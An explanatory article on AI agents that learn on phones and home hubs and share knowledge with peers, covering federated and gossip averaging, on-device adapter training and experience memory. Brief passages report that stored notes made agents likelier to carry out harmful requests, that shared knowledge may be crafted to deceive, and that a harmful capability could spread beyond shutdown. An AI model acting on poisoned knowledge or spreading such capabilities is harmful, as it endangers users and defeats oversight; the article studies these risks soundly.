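# Safety and coordination of AI agents that learn on their own devices

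## From one central model to many agents that learn locally

In decentralised on-device learning, many separate AI agents each keep learning on the device where they run, such as a phone, robot, car or home hub, and share some of what they learn with one another. Companies usually train one model in a data centre, stop the training and ship the same copy to every customer, and that copy does not change until the next release. Researchers in several fields have proposed the decentralised alternative under different names, and they disagree about how much of the learning should stay local and whether anybody should coordinate it. They want agents that adapt to their owners and to a changing world without depending on one company's servers. This adaptation also makes safety harder, because testing a frozen model once covers every copy, but if a million agents have each learned something different,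 testers must examine all of them or justify examining fewer.

### Weights, gradients and agents

A modern AI model is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. What the model can do depends on their values. Training is the search for good values, and inference means running the formula on a new input to get an output.

The search needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the model's output on an example is bad and small when it is good. It also needs the gradient: a list with one entry per weight, recording how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

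θ_new = θ_old − η ∇F(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, F for the average loss over the training examples, ∇F for its gradient and η for a small step size. A training run repeats this update thousands or millions of times. The examples affect the update only through F, so whoever supplies them strongly influences what the model becomes.

Training takes much more memory than inference. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) explains that the device must store three extra values for each weight being trained (its gradient and two numbers for the optimiser), as well as intermediate results until the training step ends. Engineers usually reduce this memory use by freezing the large model's own weights and adding an adapter, a small set of trainable weights.

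A model maps inputs to outputs. An agent uses one or more models to get something done over time. It takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action, carries it out through software or motors, and observes the result. An assistant that reads the calendar, turns down the heating and orders milk is an agent, while a keyboard model that ranks three candidate words barely qualifies. The assistant's behavior can change because its weights change. It can also change with the weights unchanged, if the assistant stores lessons from past tasks in an experience memory and retrieves them into its prompt when they look relevant. Both count as on-device learning. Most of the research below concerns weights, but the phone assistants of 2026 rely on retrieval.

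### Four ways to arrange the learning

A hypothetical street has twelve houses, each with a hub that runs an assistant to manage heating, locks, shopping and messages. The nurse at number 3 works nights and sleeps during the day. Number 8 has a new baby. The retired teacher at number 11 talks to the hub mostly in Welsh. Each household owns its hub, the hubs come from more than one manufacturer, and nobody is in charge of the street.

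Under central training, a manufacturer gathers data in its data centre, from these households or from elsewhere, trains a model there and sends every hub the same copy. Under federated learning, the manufacturer's server sends out the current model, and each hub trains it on the household's own records and returns an update, usually a change to the weights. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model back. Peer-to-peer learning removes the server. The hub at number 3 swaps updates with the hubs at numbers 2 and 5, which swap with others, so what it learned reaches the hub at number 11 after several exchanges, diluted by what the other hubs learned. In isolated local learning, each hub trains on its own records and sends nothing. Its model fits the household most closely but learns from the narrowest range of events, since one house may go twenty years without a burst pipe.

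| Arrangement | Where the data sits | Where training happens | Who coordinates | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | The company's data centre | The data centre | The company | One model, identical copies |
| Federated learning | Each device | Each device, with a server combining updates | The server's operator | One shared model, sometimes with private parts |
| Peer-to-peer learning | Each device | Each device | Nobody, or neighbours by agreement | Similar models, or a family of related ones |
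| Isolated local learning | Each device | Each device | Nobody | A different model on every device |

Real systems mix these approaches. For example, Geyko and colleagues describe central training followed by isolated learning. A server first trains an adapter on data from many users so that the model can perform the task, and the phone then trains a second adapter on one person's history.

The meaning of "federated" has also changed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defined it as keeping raw data on each client and allowing only focused updates to leave. Five years later, a Google group that included some of the same people proposed a new definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, clients must control their data, the computations that may use it and how well those computations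 anonymise it, regardless of where the computing happens. In Google's newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a server's processor that can prove to an outsider which program they are running. The server computes all the gradients. Google calls this federated learning, but by the columns of the table it is central training under cryptographic restrictions. Most research papers still use the older sense, with training on the device.

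What chiefly separates learning on many devices from learning in one place is the data. Textbook training assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed: each is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, as if from a well-shuffled deck. Kanjo and Aslanov (2026), in *Node Learning*, write the situation on real devices as

(x, y) ~ p_i(x, y | c_i(t))

where x is an input and y the right answer. The subscript i means that each device has its own distribution. The context c_i(t) covers things like location and battery state, and because it varies with time t, so does the distribution. Data of this kind is non-identical (the literature says "non-IID"). On the street it is non-identical between houses, because number 11 hears Welsh and number 3 does not, and it is non-identical over time, because the baby at number 8 will start sleeping through the night.

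Suppose the assistant has a single weight θ, the bedroom temperature at ten in the evening, and the loss is the squared distance from what the household wants. The household at number 3 wants 17 degrees and the one at number 8 wants 21. If each hub learns its own θ, it finds the right value and has no loss. The shared θ that minimises (θ − 17)² + (θ − 21)² is 19, which is two degrees wrong in both houses. A bigger model can avoid this if its input distinguishes the houses. Otherwise the designers must choose between one compromise model for everybody and different models for different houses, which would lose them the convenience of testing only one.

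### Three statements of the vision

The first proposal was also the most radical. In *Collectionless Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Marco Gori and Stefano Melacci of the University of Siena object to collecting data at all, wherever it is kept. They set three rules. An agent may read an existing collection only as a stream, and may not keep it for later training. It may not store the stream from its own sensors. Nor may it store sequences of its internal representations, since that would be a way round the second rule. An ordinary learner that has seen n samples may hold some number f(n) of them that grows with n, whereas a collectionless learner may hold only O(1), a buffer of fixed size however long the agent runs. The hub at number 11 could listen to Welsh for a decade and keep perhaps the last few seconds of sound. Everything else it knew about Welsh would have to be in its weights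 or in explicit rules, both of which Gori and Melacci permit.

Gori and Melacci argue that intelligence can't require an archive, because animals learn to see and act without storing everything they have seen. A machine without an archive also has no stored data to leak, sell or monopolise. Animals do learn this way, but they also begin life with a great deal of inherited structure. Gori and Melacci rely on this themselves when they write of "genetic structures" that form over generations of agents. The nearest thing engineers have today is a pre-trained model, which is built from exactly the collections that the rules ban. Gori and Melacci acknowledge that, for the extreme version of their proposal, with a buffer of one sample, they know of no machine-learning agent that can generalise.

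The rules also exclude tools that others in the field depend on. They forbid replay, in which a network trains again on stored examples of old tasks so that it does not forget them. They also forbid an experience memory that keeps records of events, although they might allow one that kept only distilled rules. *An Introduction to Cognidynamics* (Gori, 2024) provides some theory for the programme by treating an agent's whole life as one optimisation problem, to be solved forwards in time with no recording to go back to. Gori imagines devices forming "a society of intelligent agents" instead of being "lazy clients" of the cloud, as they are today. Gori and Melacci (2025) made the case again at a neural-networks conference in *Position Paper*.

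Gori and Melacci mention that agents could exchange concise pieces of information, but say little about how. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) focus on this exchange in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*. They combine it with continual learning, meaning learning from an unending stream of data and tasks with no separate training phase, and call the result shared experience lifelong learning. Each agent needs to take in knowledge from its own sensors and from other agents, reuse it on new tasks, ask for or send specific pieces of it, and organise all this with no central authority. Suppose number 8 installs a heat pump and its assistant spends a fortnight learning to run it well. When number 3 buys the same model, its assistant asks the others on the street and starts from what number 8's assistant has learned.

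Hubs in different houses can exchange raw data, model weights, parts of a model or symbols. Raw data needs little processing before it is sent, but it uses more bandwidth and reveals information about the household. Weights are more compact but usually work only if both hubs run the same kind of model, which is an obstacle on a street where the hubs come from several manufacturers. Parts of a model, such as adapters, are smaller still. Symbols, such as written rules, are the most compact but require a common language. Soltoggio and colleagues find no settled protocol among the early studies and suspect that a single protocol for all purposes may not be desirable.

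The article suggests two ways to measure whether sharing helps: comparing what n agents and a single agent achieve in the same time, and comparing how long each takes to reach a given level. It illustrates these measures with curves that it describes as fictional, which sketch trends from small studies. It also predicts that the collective's lead will shrink if the set of tasks stays fixed, because a lone agent will eventually learn them all too. The whole scheme depends on the assumption that agents share knowledge "not to deceive or undermine the performance of other agents", which the article states early and then mostly leaves undiscussed. This assumption is reasonable for robots in one research fleet, but somebody would have to make it true for hubs that belong to different households and come from competing firms.

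Kanjo and Aslanov go further in another direction, by dropping the common task. Much peer-to-peer learning, they point out, removes the server but still has every device working towards one shared model. In Node Learning each device, or node, is a learner in its own right. It adapts continuously to its own data, keeps its own model, may have its own objective, and trades knowledge with whichever peers happen to be in reach when that looks useful. The formal version has two steps. Node i first learns alone,

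θ_i ← U_i(θ_i, D_i, c_i)

where D_i is its local data, c_i its context and U_i any learning rule. If neighbours are available it then merges what they offer,

θ_i ← M_i(θ_i, {θ_j}, c_i, c_j)

where j runs over the neighbours of the moment and M_i is any rule for combining. If M_i ignores the neighbours, the node is learning in isolation. If every M_i takes an average, the result is ordinary peer-to-peer learning. The case that interests Kanjo and Aslanov lies between these: a roadside camera that estimates traffic flow passes its representation of motion to a mobile device that tracks pedestrians, and both improve although they want different things.

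Because U_i and M_i can be nearly anything, the definition rules out very little and predicts very little. Kanjo and Aslanov call their work a concept paper, and leave convergence guarantees and exhaustive benchmarks for later. Some of its numbers are also optimistic. They estimate the memory available to a group of small devices by adding up what each device holds, about two megabytes apiece. The sum is right only if no two devices store the same thing and all of them stay within reach, and devices on the same street would probably store much the same thing. Their minimum conditions for a fair test are more useful: data that is non-identical and keeps changing, connections that drop out, and no persistent coordinator. High accuracy on a controlled laboratory network with a hidden scheduler would be little evidence of how well Node Learning works.

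A fourth paper restores some of the central control that the other three removed. In *Networked AI*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) also want varied agents that evolve through interaction, but they place a regulation layer above them. Each agent's next state depends on its present state, what its neighbours send, the environment and a control signal u_i(t) from this layer. The signal restrains local changes to keep the whole system stable. This is a sensible response to the worry that a crowd of learners may drift, but whoever computes u_i(t) for every agent holds much of the central power that decentralisation was meant to remove. The four proposals differ more on how much steering a population of learning agents needs, and who should provide it, than on algorithms.

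### The promises

Four gains recur across this literature, and for now they are best read as claims to be tested.

The first is privacy. If the nurse's records never leave number 3, no company can lose or misuse them. But updates do leave, except in isolated learning, and Geyko and colleagues note that outsiders can use gradients to reconstruct the data behind them. Another is resilience. Soltoggio and colleagues argue that the collective loses little when some agents fail, and new agents can acquire the knowledge that remains, whereas the failure of one central model that controls large systems can be catastrophic. This argument is strongest when devices fail independently, but twelve hubs with the same base model and the same bug can all fail on the same night.

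Continual learning is meant to keep models from going out of date. An assistant that learns continually can adapt to a new baby in the household this week instead of after next year's release. It can also learn things its owner would not have wanted, and without releases there is no scheduled point at which anyone checks what it has learned.

The promise about power is the hardest to assess. Gori and Melacci expect massively distributed computation to weaken the control of a few companies and governments, and Soltoggio and colleagues hope for a "democracy of AI" in place of a few large models. Yet every practical scheme so far for language models on small devices depends on a base model that somebody else trained, and on hardware and an operating system that somebody else controls. Advocates often add a fifth promise, lower energy use. Kanjo and Aslanov expect savings, but Gori and Melacci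 concede that any comparison with data centres is arguable when computation is spread over countless devices.

Soltoggio and colleagues themselves warn that knowledge from another agent may be wrong, or that an attacker may have designed it to deceive. They also warn that an agent could acquire an unethical or illicit capability and spread it before people can intervene, and that shutting down some of the agents may then not remove it.

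### What exists in late 2026

The language models on phones still follow the older, centralised approach. Both iOS and Android include one, and Geyko and colleagues report that these models ship with identical weights to every user and do not learn from the messages and emails stored on the phone. The phone personalises through retrieval, finding a few relevant items in the user's data and putting them in the prompt. Personal agents built on such models therefore adapt mainly through what they store and look up, while their weights stay fixed.

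Apple describes two on-device models in its current generation, one with three billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which it activates between one and four billion depending on the request. Apple trains neither model on users' private data or interactions. Outside developers could previously add their own adapters, which they trained on their own computers with Apple's toolkit and packaged with their apps. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page now lists version 26.0.0 as the toolkit's last release and as incompatible with version 27 of the operating systems. When a developer asked about an update in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." This change shows that Apple decides whether the model on a phone may change, which bears on the promise about power. It does not take away on-device learning,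 because the adapters never learned on anybody's phone.

Federated learning has been used in production for years for narrow tasks. Google has used it on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and suggested replies, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri and for its keyboard. The models are tiny by current standards. In 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 10 to 20 million parameters, because of what phones and networks can handle, and judged models with billions of parameters out of reach even with adapters. Apple's smaller phone model is at least 150 times that limit.

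Scheduling was also a problem, because phones could train only while on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. In one 38-day run for a Japanese keyboard model, 35.5 million devices were available to the old system, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. With the new system, in which phones only encrypt and upload data, Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Moving the learning off the device has widened coverage and sped up training. The largest models they have trained this way have 10 million parameters, so the change has not yet led to bigger models. The company with perhaps the longest production record in federated learning is now moving away from this literature's vision of local learning, at least for its keyboard.

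Peer-to-peer systems are at an earlier stage. The Siena group has built a platform called UNaIVERSE, which a startup now backs. *UNaIVERSE* (Melacci, Di Maio and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a peer-to-peer model of the Web for people and AI agents. The platform's website (UNaIVERSE, *The new Web for Human-AI Agents*) advertises continual learning and data that stays on the owner's devices. The experiment in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation instead. Seventeen people and 19 language models chatted in rooms of four for three minutes at a time and then guessed who was human. The experiment is decent evidence that the network can carry a conversation between scattered agents, but it didn't test whether they can learn from one another. The platform also still relies on a central root server, which issues the time-limited tokens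 agents use to prove who they are.

Some research prototypes can both learn and share what they learn without a central server. Soltoggio and colleagues review several: reinforcement learners that request from each other the parts of a network that suit a task, robots that pool records of catastrophic actions so that others can avoid repeating them, and image-reading systems that help radiologists find anatomical landmarks by sharing stored experience. None is a consumer product, and funders still treat combining lifelong learning with serverless sharing as a research goal. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a fellowship called CollEdge at the Swiss institute EPFL to design and implement devices that do both, with trials planned in healthcare, robotics and battery monitoring.

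Node Learning, Networked AI and the strict form of Collectionless AI are proposals. No street like the one above, where assistants of different makes retrain themselves and teach their neighbours, appears in these sources. But on-device training, the most basic ingredient, has been demonstrated. Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for a three-billion-parameter model on an ordinary iPhone 17 Pro, and these improved personalisation as much as adapters trained on a server.

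## How a device learns and shares what it has learned

### Fitting training into a phone

An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory, and iOS shuts down an app that uses more than about 6 GB. A model with three billion 16-bit weights fills 6 GB by itself. Training all the weights also requires a gradient and two optimiser values for each one, which brings the total to 24 GB at the same precision, not counting intermediate results. Geyko and colleagues stayed under the limit by using low-rank adaptation, quantisation and gradient checkpointing, which are techniques from server-side training.

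Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to make an adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and each layer multiplies its input x by such a matrix, W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only part that training changes:

y = (W + BA)x

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. If B is 2,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 2,000, the adapter contains 32,000 weights, less than 1% as many. The inner dimension that B and A share, here 8, is the adapter's rank. BA is still a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, so the adapter can change every weight in W, but not all of them independently.

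Only B and A need gradients and optimiser values, so LoRA removes most of the extra memory that training needs. It removes only about a third of the arithmetic, by skipping the gradients for W. The phone must still run every example forwards through the whole frozen model and then carry the gradient backwards through it. On the iPhone, the adapter's own calculations took 4 to 7% of each training step, and the frozen model took nearly all the rest.

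Quantisation shrinks the frozen weights by storing them less precisely. The phone keeps each weight as a 4-bit integer q, which has 16 possible values. Each group of 64 neighbouring weights shares a scale s and an offset β, and the phone reconstructs a weight as sq + β when it needs it. The model then takes up roughly a quarter of the space. Training changes the adapter instead of these weights, so the rounding doesn't interfere with the tiny changes that training makes.

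Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed for intermediate results, or activations. The backward pass needs activations from every block of the model (this one has 36), and they take up more memory as examples get longer. With checkpointing, the phone keeps only the input to each block and recalculates the rest when the backward pass reaches that block. This requires an extra forward pass and makes training 15 to 23% slower on examples of the same length. Without checkpointing, iOS stopped the training run on examples of 512 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). Checkpointing allowed training on examples of 1,024 tokens in 4.1 GB of memory. Even with all three techniques, a model with eight billion weights could train only on examples too short to be useful.

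### What the iPhone run cost and what it gained

Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for SmolLM3-3B, an open model, on reviews by five people, who had each written between 405 and 987. The task, taken from the personalisation benchmark LaMP, was to predict how many stars the person had given a product. Each run made three passes over one person's reviews and trained rank-8 adapters on two matrices in every block.

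The phone started training at 166 tokens per second. As it heated up, iOS slowed the processor, and training settled at 83 to 89 tokens per second for the rest of the run. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes. Pausing between steps or training in bursts kept the phone cooler but completed fewer steps per hour than training without a break.

Energy use was steady at about 0.04 joules per token, so the cost of an adapter is easy to work out in advance. For the person with 405 reviews, a typical example was about 530 tokens long:

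405 records × 3 passes × 530 tokens ≈ 644,000 tokens

644,000 tokens × 0.04 J ≈ 25.8 kJ

The battery holds 55.6 kJ, so this is 46% of a charge. The measured figure was 26.2 kJ, or 47%, over an hour and three quarters. With the longest history, which had 987 reviews, the device emptied a full battery when the run was 55% complete.

A phone on its charger avoids this problem, and training while plugged in took only 5 to 10% longer. But iOS did not let the test app use the graphics processor in the background, so the app had to stay open with the screen on. Few people would give up their phone for two hours of training. Geyko and colleagues want operating systems to allow training while a phone charges with its screen off, as they already allow photo indexing and backups.

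Some of the energy use came from software built only for inference. MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, contained a fast routine for the backward pass, but no code called it and it gave wrong results. After Geyko and colleagues repaired it, the 405-review run used 26.2 kJ instead of 39.3 kJ. Nine of the ten other software packages they examined had no such routine. Developers can also speed up training by putting adapters on fewer blocks. In one test, adapting only the last 24 of the 36 blocks raised the phone's training speed by 34 to 45% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

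The researchers measured quality on a different LaMP task, tagging movies, with 100 people who had much shorter histories. The median person had 36 records, which took the phone three minutes to learn. Adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, and adapters trained on a server raised it from 36.1% to 48.8%. When the researchers gave people server-trained adapters based on someone else's history, the gain shrank from 12.7 points to 1.2, so the adapters had learned about individuals.

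Most people gained little, however. The 12-point gain is an average over queries, most of which came from people with long histories. Averaged over people, the gain from the phone's adapters was 2.7 points. The eight people with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Movie tagging was also the most favourable of the seven tasks. In the server tests, news categorisation improved by less than a point, and results on two writing tasks got slightly worse. The study is strong evidence that a phone can train an adapter as well as a server can, but weaker evidence that most owners would notice an improvement.

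Until recently there was little evidence from real phones. In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2027) surveyed 13 earlier methods for fine-tuning language models on users' devices. Seven had only been simulated on servers, four had run on developer boards or PCs, and two had run on phones. MobileFineTuner is a C++ training library that developers can build into an ordinary phone app. It moves weights that aren't in use to the phone's storage and trains less often when the battery runs low. Its creators used it for a campus health assistant that adapts to one person's sleep, heart rate and activity records without sending them anywhere. The current version uses only the phone's main processor. Geyko and colleagues report that it handles models of up to about a billion parameters, a third the size of their own.

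### Learning by keeping notes

An agent with an experience memory learns without any of this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the mechanism. When the agent finishes a task, it has a record of what it did and some feedback on how that went. It condenses the two into a short note, such as "the heat pump needs forty minutes to warm the bathroom", and adds the note to its memory M. When a new request x arrives, the agent looks up the most relevant notes, M(x), and puts them into the prompt along with the request. Its output is

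y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ is the model with its fixed weights θ, and the square brackets join the two pieces of text. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the agents retrieved three notes at each step. Some had a memory that the researchers had filled beforehand and then fixed, and others went on adding notes as they worked. Only the second kind learns on the device after its owner takes it home.

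Notes take up almost no storage, but the agent has to read them again with each request. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so a rough estimate from the iPhone figures is that reading a token should use around 0.013 joules, and reading 600 tokens of notes about 8 joules. Training the 405-review adapter took 26.2 kJ, enough to read the notes for about 3,300 requests, or most of a year of use at ten requests a day. Training starts to look better for heavy use, or when there is more to learn than fits in a prompt.

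Notes are also easier to inspect. The nurse at number 3 can read and correct the hub's notes about her shifts, whereas the same knowledge in an adapter is spread over thousands of numbers. But she cannot tell from the notes how the model will act on them. Zhao and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests.

Information is also easier to delete from notes than from an adapter. If the nurse wants the hub to forget one night, the hub can delete the note about it. To remove that night from an adapter, the hub would have to train a new one on the remaining records, or discard the adapter and lose everything else in it. Deleting the note isn't always enough, though, because the agent may have used it in later tasks and carried its contents into other notes.

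Developers can combine these methods. Geyko and colleagues compared retrieval from a person's records, an adapter trained on the task using many other people's data, and both together. The combination gave the best results on all seven LaMP tasks.

### Averaging through a server

Whatever a hub learns in these ways stays in one house until the hub sends something out. If two hubs run the same kind of model, the simplest way to combine what they have learned is to average their weights. Federated learning began with this idea. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called their method federated averaging. In each round, a random selection of the available devices train the server's current model for a few passes over their own data. The server then takes a weighted average of the results:

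θ_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) θ_k

Here θ_k is the model that device k returned, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all the devices in the round. A hub with 900 examples therefore counts nine times as much as a hub with 100.

This is the same as central training if every device takes part and takes exactly one step, θ − η∇F_k(θ), using all its data. The weighted average of the resulting models is θ − η∇F(θ), where F is the average loss over everybody's examples. A data centre with all the data in one place would take the same step. But this method needs a round of communication for every training step, and a phone may join only a few rounds a day. McMahan and colleagues had devices take many steps between averages instead, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. This is no longer equivalent to central training, because each model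 moves towards its own device's data before the server averages it with the others.

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks may not produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging works because every device starts each round from the same model. Hubs from different manufacturers do not share a starting point, so they could not simply average their weights.

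### Averaging between neighbours

Without a server, each device can average with whichever devices it can reach. Researchers call this gossip averaging. Device i replaces its weights with a mixture of its own and its neighbours':

θ_i ← Σ_j G_ij θ_j

The numbers G_ij form the mixing matrix, and G_ij is zero if devices i and j have no link. *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication* (2019) gives the usual conditions: no entry is negative, the matrix is symmetric, and every row and every column adds up to 1. Because the rows add up to 1, devices that already agree stay as they are. Mixing also never changes the average over all devices, because the columns add up to 1, so any agreement they reach is on the average of what they started with. In training, the devices alternate between learning steps on their own data and rounds of mixing.

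Suppose the hubs at numbers 3, 5, 8 and 11 form a ring in that order, so each is linked to two others. The model is again a single weight, the bedroom temperature at ten in the evening. After learning alone, number 8 (the house with the baby) has settled on 21 degrees and the other three on 17. In each round, every hub takes the plain average of its own value and those of its two neighbours. The last column gives the total disagreement, which is the square root of the summed squared distances from the overall average of 18.

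| Round | Number 8 | Number 5 | Number 11 | Number 3 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21.00 | 17.00 | 17.00 | 17.00 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 18.33 | 18.33 | 18.33 | 17.00 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 18.33 | 17.89 | 17.89 | 17.89 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 18.04 | 18.04 | 18.04 | 17.89 | 0.13 |

House number 3 is opposite number 8 and has no link to it. Its value stays at 17 in the first round, because it averages its own 17 with 17 from each of its two neighbours. Number 8's value reaches it in the second round through those neighbours. The disagreement falls to a third of its previous size each round.

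That factor of one third is the mixing matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies one particular pattern of values. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all the values agree, while the second-largest belongs to the disagreement that dies out most slowly. Subtracting the second-largest from 1 gives the spectral gap. According to *Moshpit SGD* (2021), the number of rounds needed to agree within some tolerance grows in proportion to 1 divided by this gap.

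On a ring of n devices, 1 divided by the gap grows like n². With equal mixing weights of one third, reducing the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement to 1% of its initial size takes five rounds on a ring of four houses, 50 on a ring of twelve and about 3,500 on a ring of a hundred. On a two-dimensional grid of n devices whose edges wrap around, 1 divided by the gap grows only like n. If every house is linked to every other, one round is enough, but each of a hundred hubs then has to send its model to 99 others.

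These figures make sparse networks look worse than they are, because they reflect the pattern that takes longest to even out, in which one side of the ring is too warm and the other too cool. Differences between neighbours vanish much sooner. *Beyond spectral gap* (2022) points out that an infinite ring has a spectral gap of zero. Theories based on the gap therefore imply that its devices can't learn together at all, even if they all draw on identical data.

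*Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) shows that the error caused by random noise in each device's training steps depends on an average over all the eigenvalues rather than on the gap. For the ring of a hundred houses, the older worst-case term is about 380 and the newer one is about 12. This improvement requires the noise to be independent across devices. Lasting differences between households are not independent noise, so they can still form the slow patterns.

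Links between hubs on a real street would also drop and reconnect. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) shows that the hubs can still reach agreement even if some rounds make no progress, as long as disagreement shrinks by some fixed proportion over each longer stretch of rounds. A hub that goes offline for an evening therefore only slows the others down.

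In small simulations, gossip learning has worked about as well as training with a server. *GLow* (Belenguer, Pascual and Navaridas, 2025) simulated networks of 8 and 16 agents that learned to classify images, with links ranging from none to one between every pair. The simulations included agents with no images of their own, which could improve only through their neighbours. Accuracy reached 98% on handwritten digits and 75% on small colour photographs, similar to central training and federated averaging. However, the federated comparison spread the images evenly and at random across the agents, which is the easiest case for averaging.

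### When the average suits nobody

The ring in the example converges on 18 degrees, which is one degree too warm for three of the households and three degrees too cool for the baby. A denser network would only reach the same wrong temperature sooner. Training between rounds doesn't help either, because it pulls number 8 back towards 21 and each round of mixing pulls it down again. The mismatch can also be much worse. McMahan and colleagues define non-identical data as the case where one device's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all devices.

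One solution is to agree on the parts from which the models are built, and to let each household put them together in its own way. Rostami, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition*, did this with an algorithm called CoLLA. The weights for a task t are

θ(t) = L s(t)

where L is a shared dictionary of useful patterns, and s(t) is a short list of numbers, mostly zeros, that tells how much of each pattern the task needs. In the bedroom example, the dictionary might hold two patterns, "17 degrees" and "4 degrees more". Number 3 would use only the first and number 8 would use both, so the two houses could share a dictionary and still have different temperatures.

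Each CoLLA agent does not share its data or its lists s(t). It learns its own version of L and exchanges it with its neighbours, and a standard optimisation method gradually makes the versions agree. Rostami and colleagues tested this on four problems, including detecting land mines from radar images and predicting exam scores in London schools. They measured how much previous learning improved the first attempts at a new task. On a survey about which computers people would buy, the improvement was 51% when 19 agents shared what they learned, compared with 38% when agents learned alone. For the London schools, sharing made almost no difference (29.6% compared with 29.3%).

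Networks with more links generally learned faster. It is less clear whether the agents performed better in the long run, because the article states both that collaboration raises final performance and that the two methods finish at the same level. CoLLA also makes assumptions that would not hold on a street, namely that the models are linear, the agents all work in step, and the links between them never change.

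### What a device can send

Le, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Distributed Continual Learning*, compared agents sharing training examples, whole models and modules, which are self-contained parts of a model. Each agent faced its own sequence of tasks and had a limited communication budget. To share examples, an agent picked out the ones it did worst on and asked its neighbours for similar ones. As the tasks got harder, sharing examples became less efficient than sharing model weights, because a single example carries little information. Sharing modules gave the best performance with the least communication, and combining several kinds of sharing improved the results further.

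Modules probably do well because they avoid the main weakness of each alternative. An agent can take only the module that suits its current task, so it doesn't have to compromise with neighbours whose tasks are different. The agents' models don't have to be identical either, as long as each has a place where the module fits.

Masks are another way to send part of a model. A mask marks which weights of a fixed network to use for a given task. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023) argues that masks suit decentralised sharing because each one isolates the knowledge for a single task. An agent can request the mask it needs without disturbing what it already knows. But Soltoggio and colleagues note that this works only if all the agents have the same underlying network.

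The sizes below are rough estimates for a language model with three billion weights.

| What the device sends | Size | What the receiver needs | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | Small for text, large for images and sound | The same input format | Shows the household's records directly |
| All weights | 6 GB at 16 bits each | The same model and, for averaging, a common starting point | Contains no records, but others may be able to reconstruct some |
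| An adapter | A few megabytes | The same base model | As for weights, and it may reflect one household only |
| A mask | Up to 375 MB, at one bit per weight | The same fixed network | Hides the records, but shows which tasks the household has |
| Written lessons | A few kilobytes | A language both agents can use | Anyone who receives them can read them |

McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less. At that speed, sending all the weights would take at least an hour and 40 minutes, while an adapter would take a few seconds. This is one reason adapters are attractive for sharing as well as for training. Written lessons are smaller still and, like raw examples, don't require the hubs to run the same kind of model. They can also be very revealing. "Turn the heating down at nine because she leaves for the night shift" is a useful lesson, but a burglar could use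 it to work out when the house is empty.

Agents can broadcast whatever they learn or ask for knowledge when they need it. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that broadcasting gets new knowledge to every agent quickly but may flood a large network with repeated information. Asking saves bandwidth, but an agent must be able to describe what it needs, and it can miss useful knowledge it didn't know to ask for.

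### Asking a neighbour

*Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning* (Tarale, Rietman and Siegelmann, 2025) describes a system called PEEPLL in which agents exchange answers but not weights. When an agent can't confidently name an image, it sends the image to its peers. Each peer works out its own answer and replies only if its confidence is above a threshold. The first agent then filters the replies and learns from those it accepts as if they were correct labels. It also replays stored examples of earlier classes.

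PEEPLL depends on agents estimating when they are likely to be right. Its confidence score averages three measures: how close the new image is to remembered images of the same class, how similar its spread of possible interpretations is to theirs, and how strongly the model prefers one answer over the others. The agent then filters its peers' answers based on what those peers have seen. For example, it rejects "otter" if a peer with otters in its memory gives a different answer. Among the remaining answers, it accepts the one with the highest average confidence across the peers that gave it.

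In the main experiment, one agent learned new classes with help from 19 peers. The researchers had trained each peer on 5 to 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. The peers were 75 to 85% accurate on the classes they knew. Of the replies they chose to send, 55.2% were correct. After filtering, 83.9% of the replies the learner accepted were correct.

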